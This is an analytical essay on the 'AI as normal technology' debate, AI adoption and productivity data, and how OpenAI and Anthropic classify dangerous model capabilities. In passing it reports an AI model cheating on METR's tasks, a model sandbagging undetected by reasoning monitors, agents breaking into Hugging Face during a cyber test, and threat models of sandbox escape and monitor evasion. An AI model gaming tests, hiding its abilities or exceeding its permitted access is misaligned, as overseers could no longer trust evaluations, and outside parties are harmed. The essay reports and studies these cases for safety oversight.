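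Narayanan and Kapoor think companies will mostly want such controls because unreliable AI is bad for business. Among self-driving car developers, Waymo had a reputation for caution and became the leader, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber sold its self-driving unit. That's a small sample, and Narayanan and Kapoor also give a counterexample. Social media companies neglected safety and prospered, partly because it's hard to trace a social harm to a particular feed. Narayanan and Kapoor think regulation is needed in such cases. They leave military AI out of their analysis.

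Narayanan and Kapoor also see testing as a safeguard. They argue that a robot that stole paperclips because someone told it to fetch them "as quickly as possible" would fail long before anyone trusted it with something important. Testing can catch a system that fails openly, but a deceptive system could behave well in tests and badly afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem that AI can help to solve. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating on METR's tasks suggests that the problem is already difficult, because a good test result doesn't always show that a system can be trusted with the work.

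Alexander's group accepts controls as a way to gain time while AI is near human level. For AI beyond that level, it compares the problem to espionage. An intelligence agency protects its computers, but it also has to worry about whether its own staff are working for the enemy, which a password policy can't resolve. The analogy is persuasive if AI systems become far more capable than their supervisors, but Narayanan and Kapoor deny that this will happen.

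The two sides also disagree about what to do when it is unclear who is right. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk because the true risk might be zero and research could show this. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth until better measurements resolved the question. They put nuclear war in a different category because more observation is unlikely to settle whether it will happen. Alexander and his colleagues doubt that the categories are so distinct, since new facts can change a forecast of war too. They add that in early 2020 many people dismissed a Covid pandemic as speculative. They are right that being unsure whether a danger exists is no reason to act as if it doesn't. But it may be a reason to favour measures that would be useful either way, as many of the controls above would be.

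### AI as a social technology

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) also reject the idea that AI is a new kind of being, but for a different reason. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, they argue that large models are primarily a way for people to use information that other people have accumulated. They put such models in the same class as writing, print, markets, bureaucracies and representative democracies.

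A market price condenses what thousands of strangers know into something a buyer can act on. A baker who sees the price of flour rise uses less of it, without knowing about the bad harvest that caused the shortage. Similarly, a bureaucracy condenses people's lives into categories on a form, and a language model condenses an enormous body of text into something that answers questions. *AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026) describes this as a relationship between the model's users and the people who wrote its training text. A researcher with the right access can trace some of the model's output back to individual texts, although users seem to be dealing with a machine alone.

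Farrell (2025), in *Understanding AI as a social technology*, complains that Narayanan and Kapoor, as computer scientists, have few specific arguments about AI's social consequences. He thinks new technology spreads slowly because it requires social changes, and people fight over who will benefit from them. His approach adds to the normal technology thesis by drawing attention to those fights, for instance over who profits when a model condenses other people's writing. He doesn't claim to have the answers, and thinks the social sciences aren't ready to provide them.

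It is also less reassuring about control. Narayanan and Kapoor treat AI as a tool that people can keep under control. Nobody controls a market in that way, and Farrell stresses that markets and bureaucracies can crush individuals without anyone intending it. He and the statistician Cosma Shalizi regard the last two centuries of industrial change as a slow version of the "Singularity", the runaway transformation that some futurists expect from AI.

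Farrell and Shalizi call it a category error to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making. Their account fits a model trained only on text better than it fits the agents that companies now sell, which take actions as well as answer questions and use models trained partly on their own attempts at problems. Neither difference gives the agents motives. But a system that condenses human writing can still take actions that none of the writers took, so classifying it this way doesn't settle how capable or dangerous it is.

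### Whether "normal" rules anything out

Some sympathetic readers dislike the word "normal". In Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025), Ethan Zuckerman agrees with much of the thesis but worries that the word makes AI sound as understandable as earlier technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor now say that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world. They cite the harm chatbots have done to some users' mental health as one effect that surprised most observers.

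A bigger objection is that Narayanan and Kapoor themselves expect extraordinary change. Narayanan predicts that generative AI will mediate most knowledge work, and he and Mounk, a political scientist who interviewed him, discussed an economy in which AI has automated every task that people can specify precisely. When machines took over physical work, many people moved to mental work. If machines take over most of that too, it's unclear what work people will move to next. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the Industrial Revolution also redefined work almost completely, and that people will move into specification and oversight. That may be right, but if the Industrial Revolution counts as "normal", the word excludes little except a sudden transformation or a loss of human control.

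They partly accept this. They say they aren't sorting technologies into normal and abnormal ones, only recommending that people treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies. Their core claim is that a long causal chain connects AI's capabilities to its effects, which gives people many chances to intervene. They call the thesis "almost tautological" for anyone who shares this understanding, and they state it because believers in superintelligence don't.

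No observation could refute a claim that weak. If AI transformed the economy in three years, someone could still describe a chain of causes and say that people had failed to intervene. The thesis becomes testable only when its authors predict how fast change will happen. Alexander's group couldn't get them to commit to a timeline, and had to guess from an analogy in the essay that they meant roughly 50 to 100 years before AI moves beyond the world they describe. They do say that the effects will take decades and that 2027 will be much like 2025, and both predictions could turn out to be false.

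The thesis also has an exception, which its proponents have described in different ways. O'Reilly quotes Narayanan as saying that recursive self-improvement wouldn't break the usual patterns of diffusion. According to a footnote in the guide, however, the whole thesis might be wrong, and this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. In a July talk, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan called the framework correct "unless and until" a discontinuity occurs, perhaps through recursive self-improvement, though he added that this possibility doesn't worry him much. But Alexander and his colleagues predict a smooth curve that becomes extremely steep, not a discontinuity. Unless Narayanan says how steep a curve would count as a discontinuity, the two sides could watch the same acceleration and disagree about whether the exception applied.

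Narayanan and Kapoor say that their economic and safety arguments are largely separate, so a reader can accept one and reject the other. They made this distinction clearer in a May 2026 essay against extraordinary government intervention. Slow diffusion limits AI's effect on jobs, they argue, but an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. Their argument about misuse depends instead on whether AI helps defenders more than attackers.

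The economic argument leads to the clearest prediction, that the later stages will stay slow even when the models improve quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor plan to track when agents become capable enough to transform particular fields, and they say that passing those thresholds would test their claims about non-technical barriers much more severely. If hospitals then reorganised diagnosis around AI within a year or two, the prediction would have failed in one of the fields where they are most confident. To detect this, researchers would need to know how often doctors use AI, for which decisions, and whether the hospital now works differently, not just how many doctors have tried a chatbot.

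## What adoption and output data show

Surveys of AI use can give very different numbers for the same month because they measure different things. Suppose an accounting firm buys ChatGPT for all 100 of its employees. In a typical week, 60 of them open it and ten use it for more than an hour. The firm's AI adoption could be 100%, 60% or 10%, depending on the measure, even if it completes no more tax returns than before. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor object to most claims of rapid adoption because "deployment is not diffusion". They want to know how many people use a capability, for how long and for what.

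### Counting users and firms

OpenAI said that ChatGPT passed 1 billion weekly users in August 2026 and was citing 1.2 billion by late September, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*. In December the company again reported more than 1.2 billion users and said that over 100 million people pay, or about one user in 12, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). These figures are the company's own, and someone who asks one question a week counts as much as a programmer who uses ChatGPT all day.

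Narayanan and Kapoor criticise a popular chart that shows ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in two months, much faster than Facebook or Netflix, because social networks are of little use until a person's friends join, and Netflix required a subscription. They add that ChatGPT's growth slowed sharply once curious people had tried it. They are right that two months is too short to show whether people have changed how they work. But growth picked up again. OpenAI's disclosures, listed in IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), show that weekly users rose sixfold between August 2024 and autumn 2026, and curiosity can't explain most of that increase.

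The most useful series on firms' AI use comes from the US Census Bureau. Every two weeks it sends a survey to 200,000 businesses asking whether they used AI in the last two weeks (Willison 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultant's compilation of the results, shows the share reporting AI use rising from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 21.8% in late July 2026 and 24.6% in early October.

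The Bureau has changed the question twice. Until November 2025 it asked about AI used "in producing goods or services", which left out uses such as marketing and bookkeeping. By that measure, the share of businesses using AI was 4.6% at the start of 2024 and 10% in September 2025, according to the Economic Innovation Group. The Bureau then asked about "any of its business functions", so most of the apparent jump from 10% to 17% came from the change in wording.

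In October 2026 an executive order made the Bureau replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The share of firms answering "do not know" rose from 9.6% to 13.9%, and the share answering "yes" fell to 24.2%, according to International Business Times UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*. The timing makes confusion over the new name a plausible explanation, though nobody has established it. In the next survey, "yes" rose to 25.0%.

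The Census figure also counts every firm equally, whatever its size. If nine shops with ten employees each don't use AI and a factory with 110 employees does, 10% of the firms use AI, but 55% of the workers are employed by a firm that does. Several surveys from around the end of 2025 show a large difference between these two measures. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) gives both versions of the Census figure. The other figures come from *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) and *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), which reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia.

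| What the survey counts | Share using AI | Source |
|---|---|---|
| American firms, each counted once | 18% | Bonney and colleagues |
| American firms, weighted by number of employees | 32% | Bonney and colleagues |
| Individuals who use generative AI for work | 41% | Allen |
| Firms in four countries, according to their executives | 69% | Yotzov and colleagues |

### How much people do with it

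The executives who gave the 69% figure used AI themselves for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten reported that it had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. They expected it to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three years.

Narayanan similarly reports in his slides that 40% of American adults use generative AI but that it accounts for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. He estimates that this raises labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which is what would follow if AI made each of those hours 25% more productive. This calculation suits a chatbot better than an agent. OpenAI's "dots", for example, run all the time and act without a prompt, so the hours a person spends with them may be a poor measure of how much work the dots do.

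Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that almost a year after OpenAI released its first "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. But they add that use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. Habits therefore weren't the only obstacle, since changing the product greatly increased use.

Most firms that use AI still use it narrowly. Bonney and colleagues found that 57% of adopters used it in three or fewer business functions. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that in a Goldman Sachs survey of 2,473 graduates of its small-business programme, 86% used AI but only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations. Integration was this low even though these owners had taken a business course and were far more likely to use AI than firms with fewer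 than five employees, for which the Census figure is about 23%.

Large companies are more likely to use AI. According to Willison's averages of the Census results, around 30% of firms with at least 250 employees used it in February 2026 and 40% in October. But using AI doesn't guarantee a financial return. *‘Not a magic wand’*, from Global News, reports on a December Deloitte survey of Canadian firms in which 27% had implemented AI at scale, and only 23% of the firms using it had seen costs fall and 22% had seen revenue grow because of it. These shares can hide growth in the benefits, because a company whose savings rose from 1% to 10% of its costs would be counted the same way both times.

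### Where the gains from coding go

Software is the best place to look for larger effects, because programmers adopted AI early and their tools record every step. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of doubling productivity within a year. The company measured productivity in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally check before they go into the product. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests.

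The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average developer produced 44.3 pull requests in April 2026, 2.09 times the monthly figure in early 2025. Some of that increase might have happened without AI, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adoption, using developers whose AI use didn't change in the same months to account for company-wide trends. Their preferred estimate is that AI adoption multiplied output by 1.46. Output rose by about 12% when a developer first used AI and kept rising with further use. Two other statistical methods gave average gains of 14% to 18%, not clearly different from zero, but He and colleagues argue that these methods understate a gain that grows over time.

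The median pull request nearly doubled in length, which suggests that developers did not hit the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The gain was concentrated in newer code. In projects begun before 2022, it was about 12% and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Code review became the bottleneck. The number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose by half. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a human reviewer commented on fell from 39% to 21%. AI reviewers took over much of the work. The share of changes later reversed didn't rise, so quality didn't suddenly collapse, but this measure would miss code that works today and is hard to maintain in two years. He and colleagues consider their figures an upper bound for the industry, because this company paid for unlimited AI use and encouraged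 staff to experiment.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. Their estimates for developers who adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, shrink at each step towards a finished product:

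| Output | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits therefore rose by 180% and releases by 30%. Demirer and colleagues explain the difference with a weak-link model, in which each stage combines AI's output with human effort and neither is a good substitute for the other. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where zero would mean that the two can't replace each other at all. If both inputs have equal weight, which is only an illustration, one stage looks like this:

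Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Here X is the code supplied to the stage, H is human effort and Y is the stage's output. All three start at 1. Doubling X raises Y to 1.21, and infinite code would raise it only to 1.26, because the stage would still require human effort.

In the model, the need for human effort is fixed, but the company that He and colleagues studied reduced it by letting AI review code. This shows that a firm can move a bottleneck within months if it accepts less human checking. It is too early to tell whether that was wise, because some defects take longer to appear.

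Demirer and colleagues looked at four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, and found more new apps but no increase in total use of new apps during their first three months. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them, but the data don't show which. The marketplaces also leave out software that companies write for their own use, which could provide some of the benefit.

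### Young workers

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford reported a possible effect of AI on jobs. They used American payroll records to compare workers of different ages in occupations more and less exposed to AI. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen markedly compared with that of other workers.

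The dispute is about the cause. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, and technology companies that had overhired during the pandemic cut back. Because programming is highly exposed to AI, a slump in junior programming jobs would look like an effect of AI even if AI had not caused it. The Stanford economists accounted for shocks that hit a whole firm by comparing workers within the same firm. This is a good answer to the claim that struggling companies explain the result, but it can't rule out a general retreat from hiring junior programmers that was unrelated to AI. Canada's central bank governor, Tiff Macklem, was suitably cautious in citing "some early evidence" that AI was reducing entry-level jobs in some occupations.

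The finding doesn't contradict the executives who saw no effect on employment, because a fall in junior hiring at a minority of firms could produce both results. If AI is the cause, the fall is a partial exception to the slow adaptation that Narayanan and Kapoor expect, because a company can stop hiring graduates without the reorganisation it needs to get much more work out of AI.

### When half of firms might use AI

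The Census share rose from about 18% in late 2025 to about 22% in July 2026, or four points in eight months. At that rate, six points a year, it would reach 50% by early 2031, about 4.7 years later.

In the newer data, the share rose by 7.3 points in the 46 weeks from mid-November to early October, or about 8.3 points a year. At that rate it would pass 50% in about three years, in late 2029. Adding ten weeks of surveys made the projected date more than a year earlier, which is a good reason not to take either date very seriously.

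A straight-line projection could be too slow because adoption often follows an S-curve, growing fastest in the middle. The share rose by 2.2 percentage points in the 24 weeks to early May and by 5.1 points in the next 22. An S-curve that passes through the November and October readings and levels off at 100% would reach 50% in a little over two years. The projection could also be too fast, because the firms with the most to gain probably adopted first, and others, such as roofers and hairdressers, may never see much reason to. Adoption could then level off below 50%.

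Firms' own plans are a better guide to the next few months. TechInformed describes a US government study that compared those plans with what happened. In 2023 businesses expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%. By late 2025 their expectations had become more accurate. Just over 20% expected to use AI within six months, and just over 21% did. Such plans don't show how many firms will use AI in 2030, or how much a firm that answers "yes" will do with it.

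### Two readings of the same figures

A billion people have access to AI and a quarter of American firms use it, but most of those firms use it for only a few functions, and few executives see an effect on productivity. This is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor's account of slow diffusion predicts. Even in software, where AI has advanced furthest, most of the extra code has not become extra products.

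People who think diffusion is fast can cite the AI companies' revenue. Mediasat reports that Anthropic took in $17 billion in its last quarter and that OpenAI brings in $10 billion a quarter. OpenAI's figure equals $40 billion a year, roughly double the annualised revenue of just over $20 billion that Sherwood News reported for 2025. Revenue is better evidence of real use than the number of accounts, because customers who got nothing from the products would eventually stop paying.

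But revenue measures what customers spend on AI, which can grow much faster than what they get from it. At the company He and colleagues studied, monthly spending on Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code rose about 20-fold between July 2025 and April 2026, from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests per developer rose 1.7-fold. Spending per pull request therefore rose about 12-fold, to about $19. The purchase may still have been sensible, because $19 per pull request is cheap compared with a programmer's salary if the changes are worth having.

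## How developers decide that a model is hazardous

Developers judge how dangerous a model is by what someone could do with it and what it could do without anyone's instructions, not by how widely it has been adopted. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) use similar methods. The company chooses a harm, describes how a model could lead to it, and sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which extra safeguards become necessary. It then tests each new model and applies the safeguards if it judges that the model has reached the threshold or might have.

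### Choosing the harms

OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or do hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. It tracks a model's ability in some area only if the danger meets five criteria:

1. It is plausible, meaning that OpenAI can identify a causal path from the ability to a severe harm.
2. It is measurable, with tests that closely track the potential for harm.
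3. It is severe by the definition above.
4. It is new, in that nobody could have done the same thing at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021.
5. Its effects are either immediate or impossible to remedy.

Three areas currently qualify: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The criteria leave out many other harms. OpenAI deals with persuasion outside the framework, according to its *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. It treats help with nuclear weapons as a research category, meaning that it studies the risk but doesn't set High and Critical levels for it. Damage that builds up slowly and can still be undone doesn't qualify, however large it is. The second criterion is the oddest, because the lack of a good test for a danger doesn't make the danger smaller.

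OpenAI then writes a threat model for each harm, describing how it could happen. In cybersecurity, an attacker could use the AI model to break into military or industrial systems. Even without an attacker, a model that can escape its sandbox (the isolated environment where it runs) or get around its monitors could stop OpenAI from tracking all the other risks.

### Setting the thresholds

OpenAI has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High significantly increases an existing danger, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model that reaches Critical creates a new kind of danger, and OpenAI must have safeguards even while developing it.

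| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the whole process itself when connected to equipment |
| Cybersecurity | Automates entire attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack when given only a goal |
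| AI self-improvement | Is worth as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Works as a superhuman research scientist, or makes a generation of progress take a fifth as long as in 2024, for several months |

Anthropic's biological and chemical thresholds are similar. Its model reports label them CB-1 and CB-2, while its policy calls them non-novel and novel weapons production. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a potentially catastrophic weapon and use it. CB-2 concerns new weapons whose consequences could be as bad as those of COVID-19 or worse. A model reaches it if it can replace scarce expertise, so that a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs no longer needs to recruit one of the few hundred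 leading specialists.

Both companies compare the model with the technology of a fixed year in the past. For biology, OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's test for CB-2 uses a hypothetical world with only the best AI models of 2023. If they used current technology instead, each new model would add only a little to what competitors' models could already do, and the industry as a whole could pass the threshold through many small improvements without any one model crossing it.

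Developers can change the wording of their thresholds. In March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could "substantially uplift" the weapons development of moderately resourced state programmes. In May 2026, it revised its novel-weapons threshold to "better track the threat model of concern". A model that made a state's existing experts much faster, but couldn't replace a specialist they lacked, would come closer to meeting the 2025 threshold than the current one. The new wording may well be clearer, but Anthropic changed it when its own models were approaching the threshold.

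The current version of Anthropic's framework took effect on July 8, 2026. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI said in August it was rewriting its own framework, much of which dates from 2023. OpenAI still used its April 2025 cybersecurity criteria when it classified GPT-6 Astra on September 1.

### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical threshold

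On August 7, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of internal tests and assessments by experts. The results were too good for OpenAI to be confident that Astra fell short, but it did not yet claim that Astra met the criterion. It had rated the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at High.

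Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known security flaws into working attacks, but it might have seen those flaws in training. OpenAI therefore built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra turned these flaws into working attacks much more often than Sol did, and it also discovered and used two flaws that nobody had disclosed.

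Experts also tested Astra on a well-protected browser and operating system. It combined previously unknown flaws in the browser into an attack that, once someone opened a file, escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer. In the operating system, it started with an ordinary account and gained full control.

This is good evidence, because an attack that runs commands on the computer clearly works. But the criterion requires exploits for "many hardened real-world critical systems", without human intervention. In its announcement, OpenAI describes one browser and one operating system, and doesn't explain how much the experts guided the model. Astra had clearly demonstrated a dangerous ability, but OpenAI relied on its own judgment to conclude that the model could exploit "many" such systems.

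Tests can also make a model look weaker than it is. When OpenAI told Astra to perform badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, the model could do so without being caught by the monitors that read its reasoning. Under OpenAI's framework, the company can respond to sandbagging by finding a way of testing that overcomes it or by assuming a cautious upper limit for the model's ability. Nothing suggests that Astra held back in its cyber tests, where it did extremely well. But when a model's scores are mediocre, the possibility of sandbagging is a good reason to ask whether the developer can rule out a dangerous ability instead of whether it has seen one.

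The prospect of a Critical rating affected OpenAI's staff before it affected customers. OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cyber test. From August 7, it also paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds that new Astra models had to pass alignment tests before internal use, and that staff then had only restricted access at first. Monitors alerted people who could stop a task.

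OpenAI first gave access to the model to a limited set of organisations in the Daybreak Access programme, and Axios reported that paying ChatGPT users and developers would follow within days. Only a small group of testers got the most advanced cyber functions at first, with approved defenders next. OpenAI also made the model refuse a wider range of cyber requests from accounts that seem risky.

The framework had a stricter rule for Critical models, requiring OpenAI to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. A critique of the 2025 version, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, had already said that OpenAI hadn't worked out how it would respond to Critical abilities. OpenAI therefore had to decide which safeguards were good enough while it was preparing the model for release. On August 28, four days before it announced the rating,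 it restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra, saying that new requirements were in place. Those requirements may have been adequate, but outsiders had no earlier published standard to compare them with.

### Claude Opus 5.5 and biological weapons

Anthropic placed Claude Opus 5.5, which it released in September 2026, at CB-1 (known weapons) but not CB-2 (new ones). For models at CB-1, Anthropic promises to maintain what it calls ASL-3 protections. These include measures against theft of the model and classifiers, which are separate programs that detect and block dangerous requests or answers. Trusted users can get exemptions. A vaccine laboratory might need one because its ordinary questions can resemble a weapon maker's. So the CB-1 placement mainly restricts what people can do with Opus 5.5, whereas Astra's Critical rating also delayed development and split its release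 into stages.

At CB-2, Anthropic would apply protections at least as strong to a wider range of requests. It would also identify the most worrying ways to develop a new weapon and advise policymakers on how to detect them early. It recommends that the whole industry go further and adopt safeguards that even well-resourced attackers are unlikely to bypass, and probably security at RAND's level SL4, which is meant to stop most attacks by leading state hackers. Anthropic says it can't commit to following these recommendations on its own, so classifying a model as CB-2 would have less effect than the description of the danger might suggest.

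Anthropic has also tested whether people can get past the classifiers by tricking the model, which is known as jailbreaking. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company built an automated system to look for jailbreaks and compared it with programmes that paid outsiders to find them between April and September 2026. In October, Anthropic concluded that the system had met its goal of doing at least as well as all the participants combined. Customers can learn something about the safeguards from this result, but not whether CB-1 was the right placement.

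### Measuring uplift

To place a model at CB-1, a developer has to estimate its uplift, which is how much more a person can do with the model than with what is already available. Suppose 30 of 100 volunteers complete a laboratory task with a chatbot's help, and 28 of another 100 complete it with a search engine. The chatbot has made little difference, but researchers couldn't tell that without the second group. They also need to assign people to the groups at random so that one group doesn't start with more skill.

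*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial of this kind with 153 novices in a physical laboratory. One group could use AI models and the other had only the internet. In the group with the models, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the other group.

A difference of one person is far too small to show that the models made things worse. If two more people in the first group had finished, its rate would have been 7.8% and the models would have appeared to help. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, and a standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.2 to 2.8. The data are compatible with the models greatly reducing people's chances of finishing or nearly tripling them.

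A trial of this size would probably have missed even a large effect. If the models had doubled the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, the chance of a statistically significant result with about 76 people in each group would have been only about one in four. Raising that chance to 80% would take more than 300 people per group.

Hong and colleagues got more information from the individual tasks because many more people completed those than completed the whole sequence. They estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This suggests that the models helped, but 1, which would mean no effect, is well inside the interval.

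A modest improvement on each task could produce a larger improvement in the chance of completing a whole project. For example, if a project has three independent steps and a novice has a 40% chance at each, the chance of completing all three is 0.4³, or 6.4%. Multiplying each step's chance by 1.4, to 56%, raises the chance of finishing to 0.56³, or 17.6%. In practice the gain would probably be smaller, because the steps aren't independent. Someone careful enough to succeed at the first is more likely to succeed at the others.

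The trial provides good evidence that the models of mid-2025 could not take most novices through the laboratory work. Four of 77 people succeeded, so the true completion rate for similar novices was probably below 13%. But this doesn't rule out a small number of dangerous successes. If a thousand people tried, the trial's success rate of 5.2% would mean 52 successes, although most of those people might have managed without the model.

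The results also apply only to novices, the group CB-1 covers. CB-2 concerns a trained, well-funded team, which might use a model quite differently. The models in the trial were more than a year old by the time Anthropic released Opus 5.5, so the trial can neither confirm nor refute that model's placement. A newer model may give better advice, read a photograph of a failed experiment more accurately, or identify a mistake that the older ones missed, but only a new trial could show how much this helps novices.

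### Testing attacks on simulated networks

For cybersecurity, evaluators can have the model attempt an attack itself. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, uses cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks built for practising attacks. A model may have to find a password, use it to enter another machine and continue until it reaches protected data. The institute can then count the steps the model completes. Models have improved quickly on these ranges, and the best models of 2026 have completed long attacks from beginning to end.

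Unlike the laboratory trial, these tests have no comparison group, so they measure ability rather than uplift. A skilled human might complete the same attack, perhaps faster. That matters less if an agent works alone, because someone without the skill could then have the agent carry out the attack.

Tests on ranges also measure a model's ability to do harm more directly than tests of a chatbot's laboratory advice do. An agent uses much the same commands on a simulated network as on a real one, whereas a novice still has to carry out the chatbot's advice by hand. But a range is usually easier to attack than a well-defended company, where security staff may notice an intruder and shut it out. The results are therefore strong evidence that models can carry out long attacks on weakly defended networks, but weaker evidence that they can attack the hardened systems in OpenAI's Critical criterion.

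### Acting before there is proof

OpenAI's August statement that it couldn't rule out a Critical rating was a precautionary classification, while its September rating was based on attacks that Astra had carried out. Both classifications can justify safeguards, but only the attacks are direct evidence of a dangerous ability. An evaluator who counted every precautionary classification as a demonstrated danger would overstate what the developer had found.

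CB-1 placements can be uncertain too. *CB Threat Models*, a summary of Anthropic's report on an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, describes CB-1 as "likely crossed". The evidence includes specific advice that saved even experts substantial time. But CB-1 requires that a model enable novices to succeed, and a model could save experts time without doing that.

In November, Anthropic classified its progress partly on the basis of models it hadn't built yet. Anthropic considers its threshold for AI research met if AI could replace all its research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI has plausibly helped to double the rate of progress and continuing the trend would probably bring even greater acceleration. Doubling means making two years of progress in one. If models normally improve ninefold a year on Anthropic's measure of effective scale, they would have to improve 81-fold (9 × 9) in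 a year.

In July, Anthropic clarified that a large contribution from AI isn't enough to meet the threshold if the overall pace of progress stays constant. For example, if progress would have fallen to half its usual speed but AI tools brought it back to normal, the threshold wouldn't be met, even though the tools had doubled the speed. Anthropic says it wants to detect the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, but admits that this has been difficult to define.

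In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) quotes a company filing of November 10 in which Anthropic said it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". In its report on Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, Anthropic said that this model hadn't met it, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true. This is because the policy covers a doubling that Anthropic observes or expects.

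The filing came five days after METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports METR's best estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from roughly 1.3 to 3 times. That interval is too wide to show whether the pace has doubled. Treating the threshold as met was the more cautious choice, but it doesn't prove that AI has started to improve itself at an accelerating rate.

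### Developers as their own examiners

OpenAI and Anthropic choose the harms, set the thresholds, run most of the tests and decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, although each has a financial interest in releasing the model. At OpenAI, an internal safety group makes recommendations, which the company's leaders can reject, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on each risk report. The board and a separate trust must also approve the decision if the company's case depends heavily on the danger that competitors' models pose anyway.

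Anthropic's outside reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, and they can publish their disagreements. But a review is required only when the trust asks for one, or when a report covers a model that has crossed the AI research threshold and leaves out information that outsiders would need. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. The November decision relied on future models, so it might not require a review for the current ones.

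Anthropic gave METR unreleased models' test scores and interviews with staff, and METR's work shows how useful such access can be. But Anthropic also had the right to redact METR's review. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic founder, wrote that "we redacted a lot", in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up AI development. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, so readers have to trust METR's judgment as well as Anthropic's.

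Developers that grade their own models don't always grade them favorably. OpenAI gave Astra its highest cyber rating, which delayed a product and made it less convenient to use. But a company can also use such a rating to advertise how capable its model is. These competing incentives don't show that the rating is wrong, but they are good reasons to want an outside laboratory to repeat the tests.

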